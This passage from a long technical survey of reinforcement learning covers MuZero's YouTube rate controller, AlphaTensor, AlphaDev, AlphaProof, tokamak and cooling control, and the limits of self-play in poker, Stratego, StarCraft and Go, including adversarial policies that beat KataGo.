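Mandhane and colleagues found the extra targets "crucial" for learning the encoding dynamics well enough to search. They report no scores for an agent trained without these targets, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the finding agrees with evidence from EfficientZero, where richer feedback for the model mattered more than any other change. MuZero-RC's model has to keep track of quality and file size, though it still does not generate pixels. The engineers knew these quantities would matter, so MuZero-RC relies on human knowledge of the task in a way that the original MuZero did not.

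An earlier project, described in *Neural Rate Control for Video Encoding using Imitation Learning* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2020), relied on more human design. Its team, which overlapped with MuZero-RC's, used an evolutionary search to find good sequences of QPs and then trained a network to copy them. MuZero-RC learned from its own attempts, without such examples.

### Results on unseen videos

The researchers tested the agent on 3,062 five-second clips from a public collection of YouTube videos, at nine target bitrates between 256 and 768 kbps, four of which had not appeared in training. They trained the agent five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

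"MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression" compares two rate controllers using the Bjøntegaard delta rate (BD-rate). Each controller encodes a clip at several bitrates, which gives a curve of quality against size. The BD-rate is the average difference in bitrate between the two curves at the same quality. A BD-rate of −5% means that the new controller needs 5% fewer bits on average for the same quality.

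The team also trained a second version, Augmented MuZero-RC. Its self-competition formula replaces PSNR with PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot, so a bitrate 20 kbps below the target counts as much as an extra 0.1 dB. An agent that cannot improve the picture can still win by making the file smaller. The factor 0.005 is roughly the average PSNR gain, in dB, from each extra kbps in the training videos.

| Measure | Standard libvpx | MuZero-RC | Augmented MuZero-RC |
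|---|---|---|---|
| Bitrate at equal PSNR | baseline | −4.72% | −6.28% |
| Bitrate at equal SSIM | baseline | −3.68% | −5.11% |
| Bitrate at equal VMAF | baseline | −0.53% | −1.88% |
| Cases over the target | 64.00% | 20.34% | 16.10% |
| Cases over the target by more than 5% | 6.13% | 2.04% | 2.25% |
| Cases within 5% of the target | 71.34% | 84.14% | 70.12% |

SSIM and Netflix's VMAF are designed to match human perception of video quality more closely than PSNR does. Measured by VMAF, the augmented agent's saving shrinks from 6.28% to 1.88%, and the basic agent's almost disappears. The agents were trained to raise PSNR, so PSNR unsurprisingly improved most. The headline figure probably overstates how much smaller a video could be with no visible difference. The researchers note that VMAF could replace PSNR in the reward.

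The standard encoder exceeded its target in 64% of cases, but usually by a small amount, which Mandhane and colleagues consider acceptable in practice. Large overshoots fell from about 6% of cases to 2%. The basic agent also landed closer to the target, so it used more of its budget. The augmented agent came close less often because its reward favored staying under the target.

Individual clips show where the savings came from. In one, the scene changes just before the end. The standard encoder had run out of bits by then and encoded the last frames badly, while MuZero-RC had saved bits over the first 140 frames. In another, MuZero-RC used more bits on a reference frame, which improved every frame that followed. In a third, it lowered the quality of the first 60 frames, which were simple, to improve the more complex frames after them. It could allocate bits this way because the first-pass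 statistics describe the whole clip in advance.

The agent achieved all these results without search. Running 200 simulations for every frame would have taken too long for a practical encoder, so the researchers used the QP with the highest probability under the network's policy. The dynamics function contributed only during training and did not run in the tests, much as in Atari, where MuZero played well with a single simulation. Mandhane and colleagues did not report how much better the agent would have been with search.

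### On YouTube

In *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022), DeepMind reported an average bitrate reduction of 4% across a large and varied set of videos, after a launch on "a portion of YouTube's live traffic", meaning videos the public was watching, not live broadcasts. Kahn (2022) reported wider use the same day in *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go*, where Anton Zhernov, one of the researchers, said the system was active on most, but not all, YouTube videos.

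An hour of video at 512 kbps is about 230 megabytes, so a 4% reduction saves about 9 megabytes. The saving matters because YouTube streams so much video. The 4% figure is not directly comparable with the 6.28% from the experiment because YouTube's videos vary in resolution and length, and DeepMind did not specify which version of the agent was running or how it measured equal quality.

Deployment was easier than for most reinforcement learning systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the learned controller as replacing "a narrow codec decision inside an existing encoder". The rest of libvpx stayed the same, and the output was still ordinary VP9 video that any compatible device could play. A bad QP can blur the picture or make the file too large, but it cannot make the video unplayable.

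Some of the agent's choices differed from normal practice. Engineers usually give many bits to the first frame of a scene and to a reference frame about ten frames later. Chenjie Gu, another of the researchers, told Kahn that MuZero often gave many bits to only one of the two, because the other then needed few.

The agent also failed on slideshows, a very simple kind of video. Viewers care about the still images, but MuZero often used too many bits on the transitions, where more of the picture changes, and too few on the slides. YouTube's engineers fixed this with hand-written rules. The encoder gave the agent exact measurements, but the score did not fully describe what people wanted to see. Silver and Sutton raised the same problem about simulators, noting that someone still has to decide what counts as success.

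### Later developments

By June 2023, MuZero was helping to decide how the encoder groups frames and which frames it uses as references, as well as the QP, Google DeepMind reported in *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev*. The company said this brought further savings but did not quantify them, and it repeated the 4% figure for the original system.

The public source code of libvpx has developed along similar lines. *Release v1.10.0 Ruddy Duck* (2021) added an interface that lets an outside program take over rate control. In Debian's copy of version 1.16, the file *vpx_ext_ratectrl.h* lets that program set the QP, the grouping of frames and the weight the encoder puts on size against quality. The encoder sends the program first-pass statistics, requests a decision on each frame and then reports how many bits the frame took. If the program does not set a QP, libvpx uses its own. The code does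 not mention MuZero, but a controller like MuZero-RC needs this exchange.

The main open-source encoder for AV1, the successor to VP9, now has a similar interface for external rate control. Chang (2026) announced it as an experimental feature in May 2026 in *libaom v3.14.0 Pinkie Pie Released*, again without mentioning MuZero.

Other researchers have applied reinforcement learning to codecs that are neural networks. *Reinforced Rate Control for Neural Video Compression via Inter-Frame Rate-Distortion Awareness* (2026) describes an agent that controls the bitrate of such a codec. The agent uses one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value.

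A new format can save far more than a better rate controller. McNeal (2026) reports in *YouTube streams may look better and buffer less* that YouTube plans to introduce AV2 on its website in early 2027 and that AV2 should be 25% to 32% more efficient than AV1. The two savings can be combined, because every format still needs a rate controller. Mandhane and colleagues expect their method to work with other formats, but MuZero-RC models one particular encoder, so it would need retraining for each new one.

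## Other engineering uses: algorithms, memory allocation, cooling and fusion plasma

YouTube's rate controller could train on the same encoder it would later run in. DeepMind applied reinforcement learning to several other engineering problems, which differ mainly in what could serve as the environment. In matrix multiplication, sorting, memory allocation and theorem proving, a computer can run or check a finished answer. In fusion research and building cooling, the environment is a physical machine, and a mistake can damage equipment or leave people in a hot building.

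### AlphaTensor: matrix multiplication as a one-player game

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and neural networks spend much of their computation multiplying matrices. The schoolbook method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven but needs more additions. The saving grows with size, because a program can split a large matrix into blocks and apply the same method to the blocks, and multiplying large blocks takes far more computation than adding them. Two 4×4 matrices take 64 multiplications by the schoolbook method and 7 × 7 = 49 by Strassen's method applied twice.

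Fawzi, Balog and colleagues turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a single-player game (*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, 2022). Their program, AlphaTensor, extends AlphaZero to play it.

The state is a three-dimensional block of numbers, called a tensor, that records which products go into each entry of the answer. For example, multiplying two 2×2 matrices with entries $a_1$ to $a_4$ and $b_1$ to $b_4$, numbered row by row, gives a matrix with entries $c_1$ to $c_4$. Since $c_1 = a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_3$, the cells $(a_1, b_1, c_1)$ and $(a_2, b_3, c_1)$ each hold a 1. Eight of the 64 cells hold a 1 and the rest hold 0. For 4×4 matrices, the tensor has 4,096 cells.

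A move consists of three lists of small whole numbers, $u$, $v$ and $w$. The list $u$ selects a combination of entries from the first matrix, $v$ does the same for the second, and $w$ determines which entries of the result receive the product. Each move therefore stands for one multiplication. The program subtracts the move's contribution from the tensor:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - u \otimes v \otimes w,$$

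where the cell $(i, j, k)$ of $u \otimes v \otimes w$ is $u_i v_j w_k$. When every cell is zero, the moves played so far add up to a correct method for multiplying any two matrices of that size.

Strassen's method shows why the game needs planning. One of its products is $(a_1 + a_4)(b_1 + b_4)$, which goes into both $c_1$ and $c_4$. If this move is played first, it changes eight cells. Two go from 1 to 0, but six go from 0 to −1, so the number of cells still to clear rises from 8 to 12. The remaining six moves then clear them all.

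The reward is −1 for each move, so Strassen's method scores −7 and the schoolbook method −8. If the program reaches the move limit, it also receives a penalty based on how many more moves the leftover tensor could need.

The rules are simple arithmetic, but a move for 4×4 matrices has 48 entries, which gives about 280 trillion possible moves in arithmetic modulo 2. In that arithmetic, the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaTensor's network therefore proposes a sample of moves, and the tree search considers only those. The researchers also changed how the search values a position, giving extra weight to the best outcomes the network predicted instead of using the average, because they wanted the single best game and the game involves neither chance nor an opponent.

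AlphaTensor also used two techniques that work because the mathematics is exact. Finding the moves that clear a given tensor is hard, but it is easy to build a tensor by adding up random moves. The researchers built 5 million tensors this way, each with a known solution, and training on both these and the real game worked much better than training on either alone. They also rewrote each problem in about 100,000 mathematically equivalent forms. AlphaTensor needed to solve only one, because a solution to any of them converts back into a solution to the original.

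Training AlphaTensor took a week, with 1,600 TPU-based programs playing games and 64 TPU cores updating the network. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that arithmetic. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the count for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. Fawzi and colleagues combined the methods it found to improve the records for more than 70 matrix sizes up to 12.

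Fewer multiplications do not guarantee a faster program, so the researchers also tried adding the measured running time to the reward. On one type of GPU and one type of TPU, AlphaTensor found methods that used as many multiplications as Strassen's but ran faster. The method found for each chip was less effective on the other.

*GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F_2* (2026) describes how Kauers and Moosbauer soon improved AlphaTensor's record for 5×5 matrices with a search that moves from one correct method to another by small exact changes. In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models repeatedly rewrote a program that searches for multiplication methods, and an automatic evaluator scored each version by how few multiplications its methods needed. According to *AlphaEvolve*, this improved the best known results for 14 sizes and produced a 48-multiplication method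 for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. For 56 years, no method that also works on blocks had needed fewer than 49.

AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices needed complex numbers even when the matrices contained only real numbers. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed that requirement in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). A version in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) needs only 204 other operations, such as additions, besides the 48 multiplications. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method still works only modulo 2, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a 47-multiplication method for complex numbers as an unsolved problem.

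### AlphaDev: sorting code

Routines that sort long lists repeatedly call short routines that sort only a few items. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) treats writing these short routines as another one-player game. Its system, AlphaDev, also builds on AlphaZero and adds one low-level processor instruction at a time. The environment runs the code on test lists, and the reward depends on whether it sorts them correctly and how fast it is.

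Checking a short sorting routine is easy, because five different numbers can appear in only 120 orders. Google DeepMind (2023) compared the new routines with the existing code in the LLVM project's C++ library and reported that they were up to 70% faster on short lists and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. The LLVM project has since added the new routines to the library, which many programmers use.

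### Memory allocation: exact rules, estimated score

Google's TPU chips have a small, fast memory and a large, slow one. XLA, the compiler that translates machine-learning programs into instructions for the chip, decides which data to put in the fast memory and when. It follows rules that engineers have refined over years. In *Optimizing Memory Mapping Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wang, Sazanovich and colleagues trained a version of MuZero to make these decisions.

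The agent, MMap-MuZero, goes through the program's data in order and can copy each item into fast memory, keep using a copy that is already there, or leave the item in slow memory. Copying uses transfer time, keeping a copy occupies space for longer, and leaving the item in slow memory may delay the program. The largest program in the tests required 16,490 such decisions.

The environment tracks space and transfer time exactly, but its score is an estimate. Compiling and timing a single solution can take tens of minutes and would give the agent just one number after thousands of moves. The researchers instead measured in advance how much time placing each item in fast memory would save. The reward is the sum of these savings, which only approximates the time saved across the whole program.

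The researchers trained a new MMap-MuZero agent for each of 60 programs, for up to 24 hours, then compiled its best solution and timed it against the July 2022 version of XLA. MMap-MuZero made 33 programs faster, one of them by 87%, but its average gain was only 0.59%, and one program took about twice as long as the baseline. The reward explains much of this spread. A higher reward reliably meant a shorter running time in the three programs with the largest gains, but not in the three with the largest losses.

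Wang and colleagues also tested a hybrid that takes the faster of the agent's solution and XLA's own, and its average gain was 4.05%. The agent's solutions were the same, so the hybrid's whole advantage over the agent alone came from timing the finished programs and discarding the agent's solutions that were slower than XLA's.

### AlphaProof: a proof checker as the environment

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which uses Lean much as AlphaZero used the rules of chess. The state is what remains to be proved, and a move is a proof step. Lean either rejects the step or returns what is left to prove.

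In July 2024, DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, solved a fourth. Nature Asia (2025) describes the combined score as equivalent to a silver medal. Human contestants have nine hours for the whole contest, while AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems. For the hardest problems, it generated many variations of each and trained on them before finding a proof.

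Lean's check guarantees that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches the original question, so people translated the contest problems into Lean by hand.

### Fusion plasma: training in an imperfect simulator

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. Physicists hope to generate power by fusing atoms in such machines. Many useful plasma shapes are unstable, and the plasma drifts into the wall unless a controller keeps correcting it. TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, has 19 magnetic coils, and its controller sets their voltages 10,000 times a second.

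Engineers normally calculate the coil currents in a tokamak in advance and design several controllers that must not interfere with one another. They have to redo much of this work for every new plasma shape. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced these controllers with one neural network. The designer specifies the desired shape, position and current, and the reward measures how closely the plasma matches them.

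The researchers doubted that recordings from past experiments were varied enough to learn from, and there were few or none for new plasma shapes. They instead trained the network in a physics simulator, running 5,000 copies at once for one to three days. They used maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, which, unlike MuZero, is model-free and does not search. It trains a small network to choose the voltages and a larger one to estimate future reward. Only the small network runs on the machine, where it has 50 microseconds to respond.

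To limit the effect of the simulator's errors, the researchers measured the delays, noise and voltage offsets of TCV's real equipment and added them to the simulation. Some properties of a real plasma, such as its electrical resistance, vary between experiments and are hard to measure, so the program drew them at random for each simulated run from ranges based on past experiments. The network did not receive these values, so it had to learn to cope with any combination of them. The researchers also ended a run with a large penalty if the plasma broke a safety limit or entered conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable.

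The network then ran on TCV without further training. In the main test, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed over control after less than a tenth of a second. The network moved and reshaped the plasma for most of the next second. Its typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes in plasma current and 0.75 centimetres in shape, against goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. In another experiment, it held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

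These results show that a policy can transfer from simulator to machine, but not that it controls plasma better than conventional methods. Degrave and colleagues tested it against accuracy targets, not against a conventional controller running the same experiments. A follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), acknowledged that reinforcement learning had significant drawbacks compared with conventional control, including small persistent errors. It reported improved accuracy and shorter training, and confirmed the simulated results with new experiments on TCV.

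Researchers have since taken the approach to other machines, as in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026).

### Building cooling: learning on the live plant

Many large buildings cool their air with water from a central chiller plant. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report trials that DeepMind, Google and the equipment supplier Trane ran at two such plants. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

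Engineers can simulate a building's physics, but modelling each building accurately takes a lot of work. The agent BCOOLER therefore learned from data from the real plants, starting with recordings of the existing controller. The plants recorded sensor readings every five minutes, so a month provided only about 10,000 examples, a tiny fraction of what MuZero had for a single Atari game.

BCOOLER does not use MuZero or a tree search. It trains several neural networks to predict how much energy the plant will use after a given choice of settings, and whether readings such as water temperature will stay within their limits. Every five minutes, it makes a decision in four steps:

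1. It samples 100,000 combinations of settings that the equipment allows.
2. It discards those that the networks predict will push a sensor reading past its limit, with a margin for uncertainty.
3. It scores the rest by predicted energy use, adding a penalty where the networks disagree.
4. It sends the best combination to the plant.

Suppose the networks predict an average of 500 kilowatts for setting A, with a spread of 10, and 490 for setting B, with a spread of 30. If the penalty equals the spread, A scores 510 and B scores 520, so BCOOLER chooses A although B has the lower predicted average. Occasionally it subtracts the spread instead. A then scores 490 and B scores 460, so BCOOLER is more likely to try B and learn its actual power use. The researchers retrained the networks every day on all the data collected.

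The predictions could be wrong, so BCOOLER could not guarantee that readings would stay within their limits. The building's control system therefore checked BCOOLER's choices and could change them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that BCOOLER also returned control to the existing rules whenever it found no safe action.

One comparison alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller so that both faced similar weather. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less at the mixed-use complex. The survey describes these as two live experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one used there.

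### Comparing the uses

In December 2020, a program called ARTUmu handled the radar and tactical navigation on a U.S. Air Force U-2 spy plane during a staged missile strike, while a pilot flew the aircraft. Fortune (2020) traced the program to MuZero and a simulated radar game. The Air Force published little about ARTUmu's training or performance, so the table leaves it out.

| System | Environment used in training | Exact? | Search at deployment | Measured gain |
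|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Arithmetic on a tensor | Yes | None: the output is a finished method | 47 multiplications instead of 49 for 4×4 matrices, modulo 2 |
| AlphaDev | Code running on a processor | Yes, apart from small variations in timing | None: the output is finished code | Up to 70% faster on short lists, about 1.7% on very long ones |
| MMap-MuZero | Memory rules with estimated time savings | Rules yes, score no | None: the output is a fixed memory plan | 0.59% faster on average, or 4.05% as a hybrid |
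| AlphaProof | Lean proof checker | Yes | Yes, for up to three days per problem | Three of six olympiad problems |
| YouTube rate controller | The real video encoder | Yes | None | 4% lower bitrate |
| Tokamak controller | Physics simulator | No | None | Errors within the goals; no direct comparison with a conventional controller |
| BCOOLER | The live plant | Yes, but slow and costly to use | No tree search; compares 100,000 settings per decision | About 9% and 13% less energy |

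Every system that trained with tree search had a software environment that it could run as often as needed. The plasma and cooling controllers, which ran physical equipment, did not use tree search. AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, MMap-MuZero and AlphaProof could also fail thousands of times and keep only their best answer. The controllers had to make acceptable decisions every time, so their designers put much of their effort into limits, safety margins and fallbacks.

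The memory allocator is a partial exception, since its rules were exact but its estimated score sometimes rewarded slower programs. BCOOLER is the clearest exception, because it saved energy without any simulator. It could learn on the live plant because of four conditions that a tokamak does not meet for a new plasma shape: the existing controller had already produced usable data, decisions were five minutes apart, small breaches of the limits were tolerable, and the old rules could take over at any time.

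## Where self-play leaves weaknesses: poker, StarCraft and Go

The engineering systems in the previous section had no opponent, whereas AlphaZero trained by playing against itself. Self-play works well in games where an agent that learns to beat its latest copy also gets better against everyone else, but not all games are like this.

### Going round in circles

Suppose a training program for rock-paper-scissors always replaces the agent with the best reply to its latest version. The first agent always plays rock.

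| Generation | Always plays | Against the previous generation | Against the generation before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | – |
| 2 | Paper | Wins every round | – |
| 3 | Scissors | Wins every round | Loses every round |
| 4 | Rock | Wins every round | Loses every round |
| 5 | Paper | Wins every round | Loses every round |

Generation 4 is the same as generation 1 and just as exploitable, even though each generation has a perfect score against its predecessor and the training record looks like steady progress. Game theorists call a relationship like this, where A beats B and B beats C but C beats A, non-transitive.

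In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy plays each hand equally often, and every reply to it does equally well. If a player instead chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two hands 30% each, always playing paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, an average gain of 0.1 points per round. A learner that jumps to the best reply would then play only paper, which loses one point per round to scissors and is therefore ten times as exploitable as the old strategy.

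One remedy is to keep earlier versions as opponents. A learner facing a pool of one rock player, one paper player and one scissors player has no reason to favour any hand. Fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, applies this idea by training against the average of past play. AlphaGo's training similarly drew opponents at random from earlier versions.

Another way to reduce cycling is to change the strategy gradually. Policy gradient methods, such as the widely used PPO, shift the probabilities a little at a time, usually with a small bonus for staying unpredictable. Many researchers believed that such simple self-play failed in games with hidden information, so they designed special algorithms based on game theory. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches over 7,000 training runs, in five games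 where exploitability could be computed exactly. The special algorithms did no better than ordinary policy gradients. Careful training can therefore reduce the risk of cycling, at least in games small enough to check.

### How hidden cards break AlphaZero's search

A tiny poker game shows what goes wrong in self-play. The pot holds 2 chips. Anna draws a card that is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser, and only she sees it. She can bet 2 chips or give up the pot. If she bets, Ben can fold, which gives her the pot, or pay 2 chips to see the card. Anna always bets with a winning card. How often should she bluff with a losing one?

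| Anna bluffs with a losing card | Ben's best reply | Anna's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Always fold | 1 chip |
| Half the time | Folding and calling are equally good | 1.5 chips |
| Always | Always call | 1 chip |

If Anna never bluffs, Ben folds to every bet and she wins only the pot with a winning card. If she always bluffs, Ben calls every time, so she gains 4 chips with a winning card and loses 2 with a losing one. If she bluffs with half her losing cards, a third of her bets are bluffs, and Ben does equally well by calling or folding.

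AlphaZero's value network gives each position a single number. But if Anna has a losing card and has just bet, her position is worth 2 chips to her if Ben folds and −2 if he calls. Ben's choice depends on what he believes about her card, and his beliefs depend on how she plays when she holds the other card. Searching forward from the actual position doesn't consider how she would play that other card.

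The best strategy in poker is also a mixture of actions. AlphaZero plays its most-visited move in matches, which is fine in Go, where some single move is always at least as good as any mixture. A poker program that always bluffed in a given situation would lose its advantage as soon as Ben noticed.

A popular shortcut is to guess the hidden cards, search each guess as if everyone could see them, and average the results. In Anna's game, this treats Ben as if he knew her card. He would fold whenever she held the winning card and call whenever she bluffed, so bluffing would look worthless. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) point out in *Student of Games* that such methods are not guaranteed to converge on the best strategy, however long they search.

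### Poker programs

Most strong poker programs are based on counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). After each practice round, the program works out how much more it would have earned with each alternative action and adds the difference to that action's running total, called its regret. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets.

Suppose the program plays paper against scissors and loses a point. Rock would have won a point, so the regret for rock is 2. Scissors would have tied, so the regret for scissors is 1. In the next round, the program plays rock with probability two-thirds and scissors with probability one-third. The strategy may keep swinging from round to round, but in two-player zero-sum games the average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. After $T$ rounds, its error is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so playing four times as many rounds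 halves this bound.

In poker, the program does this calculation at every decision for every hand it might hold. Researchers used a version of CFR to solve two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. No-limit hold'em allows far more bet sizes and is too large to solve in advance.

DeepStack, which a team led by the University of Alberta introduced in 2017, recalculates its strategy during play. It does not search from its actual hand alone. At each decision it keeps two lists:

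- the probability that it would hold each possible hand, given how it has bet so far
- the amount that its opponent could expect to win with each possible hand

The program then uses CFR to solve the next part of the game for all of these hands at once, and a neural network estimates the value of later play. The network's input includes both players' probabilities of holding each hand, because a position has no definite value without them. The second list constrains the new strategy, which must not let the opponent win more with any hand than the old one did. Recalculating therefore cannot introduce a new weakness, except through errors in the calculation.

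Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professional specialists over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017. Before the match, it computed a complete strategy for a simplified version of the game. During play, it re-solved the later stages in finer detail. Each night, it worked out better responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used but the simplified game had left out.

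Pluribus, which Carnegie Mellon and Facebook presented in 2019, beat professionals at six-player poker. It combined a strategy computed in advance with search during play, and the search let each opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy doesn't protect a player from losing on average, because two opponents can jointly harm a third, even by accident, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength is its results against professionals.

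Student of Games combines the poker methods with AlphaZero's. Like AlphaZero, it grows a search tree towards the most relevant future situations, but it runs CFR on the tree. It trains on data from self-play. Schmid and colleagues proved that its play approaches an equilibrium as search grows, if the value network is accurate.

Student of Games beat Slumbot, the best openly available program for two-player no-limit hold'em, by an average of 0.7 chips a hand, where the largest forced bet was 100 chips. In Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a player whose location is usually hidden, it won 55% of games against the previous best program while running 400 simulations to that program's 10 million. Its generality made it weaker at Go, where it won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero.

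### Stratego: too many possibilities to list

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different strengths and tries to capture the other's flag. A player sees where the enemy pieces stand but not what they are. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate 10<sup>66</sup> possible arrangements for each player at the start, against about a thousand possible pairs of cards in hold'em. A Stratego program therefore cannot list every possibility, as the poker programs did.

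Their program, DeepNash, therefore did not search at all. It learned by self-play with an algorithm that changes the rewards to prevent cycling. The algorithm compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. When the agent takes action $a$ and its opponent takes action $b$, the agent receives

$$r' = r - \eta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \eta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{opp}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)},$$

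where $r$ is the ordinary reward and $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. Suppose the reference plays each hand of rock-paper-scissors a third of the time and $\eta$ is 0.2. An agent that plays rock 90% of the time then pays a penalty of 0.2 × log(2.7), or about 0.2 points, whenever it does so. Its opponent receives the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum.

In the modified game, learning settles on a single point instead of circling. That point is not yet an equilibrium of the real game, so the algorithm makes it the new reference and starts again. Perolat and colleagues prove that in small games this sequence of points leads to an equilibrium. In Stratego they used a neural network and approximate values, so the proof guides the method but does not guarantee that it reaches an equilibrium.

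DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon games website in April 2022, which put it third in the site's rankings. It also won more than 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs.

More recent work has returned to search. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, which combines self-play with search during the game. It beat the most decorated human Stratego player by a large margin and used orders of magnitude less computation and data than earlier projects.

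### AlphaStar's league

In the strategy game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map they can only partly see. Strategies can form a cycle in which an early attack beats spending everything on the economy, a solid defence beats the early attack, and spending everything on the economy eventually beats the solid defence.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached its full strength in 2019, started by imitating recorded human games. It then trained in a league of 12 agents that learned at the same time, while the program regularly stored frozen copies of them as further opponents. The agents had different jobs:

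- Main agents, one for each of the game's three factions, had to beat everybody. They spent about a third of their games playing themselves and most of the rest against frozen copies, more often those that gave them trouble.
- Main exploiters played against the current main agents to find their faults. They did not need to be good at anything else.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that beat the whole league.

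A main exploiter is like a scissors player facing a main agent that plays too much paper. The league keeps frozen copies of the exploiter, so the main agent cannot solve the problem by returning to rock and later forgetting about scissors. DeepMind also periodically reset exploiters to the version that imitated humans, so that they would look for new weaknesses.

AlphaStar reached the top Grandmaster rank with all three factions and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server. But a league needs far more computation than a single agent, and it finds only the faults that its exploiters happen to discover. Perolat and colleagues add that such methods are hard to tune and lack a theoretical foundation.

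Strong play in a strategy game does not always require a league. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for a simpler real-time game with hidden information, trained with plain policy gradients and a reward only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent led the public rankings in all ten weeks of its deployment and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Those scores show its strength against people who play normally. An opponent trained only to find its faults would be a harder test, and researchers have run that test on Go programs.

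### An adversary for KataGo

Go should be a favourable case for self-play because both players see the whole board, and some researchers have argued that circular relationships between strategies fade as players get stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo trains much as AlphaZero does, with improvements by its creator, David Wu.

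The researchers froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights. The set-up differed from self-play in four ways:

1. The adversary played all its training games against the frozen KataGo, and its network learned only from its own moves. If it had also learned from KataGo's moves, it would have learned to play like KataGo.
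2. Its search used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network for the replies. AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent thinks as it does, which would have been false here.
3. Its network started with random weights, which encouraged it to try odd strategies instead of becoming a slightly stronger KataGo.
4. Its opponent became harder in stages. Training began with an early version of KataGo that did not search, moved on to later versions and then gave KataGo more search.

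The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by exploiting something close to a technicality. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the exact scoring rules. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

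They repeated the attack on the corrected KataGo, and the new adversary found a real weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how the adversary builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it, and the adversary then surrounds KataGo's stones, which now form a ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere, often predicting a win with over 99% confidence until the move before it loses all of those stones.

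Go programs measure search in visits, the number of simulations per move. The adversary always used 600 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo but did not stop the attack from working. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. In concurrent work, Timbers and colleagues used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when the copy did not search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

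The adversary is a poor Go player. On the project's page *Human games*, Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice, describes beating it convincingly. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat novices, yet a novice beats the adversary. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, at the top level of a game where players were expected to fall into a simple order of strength.

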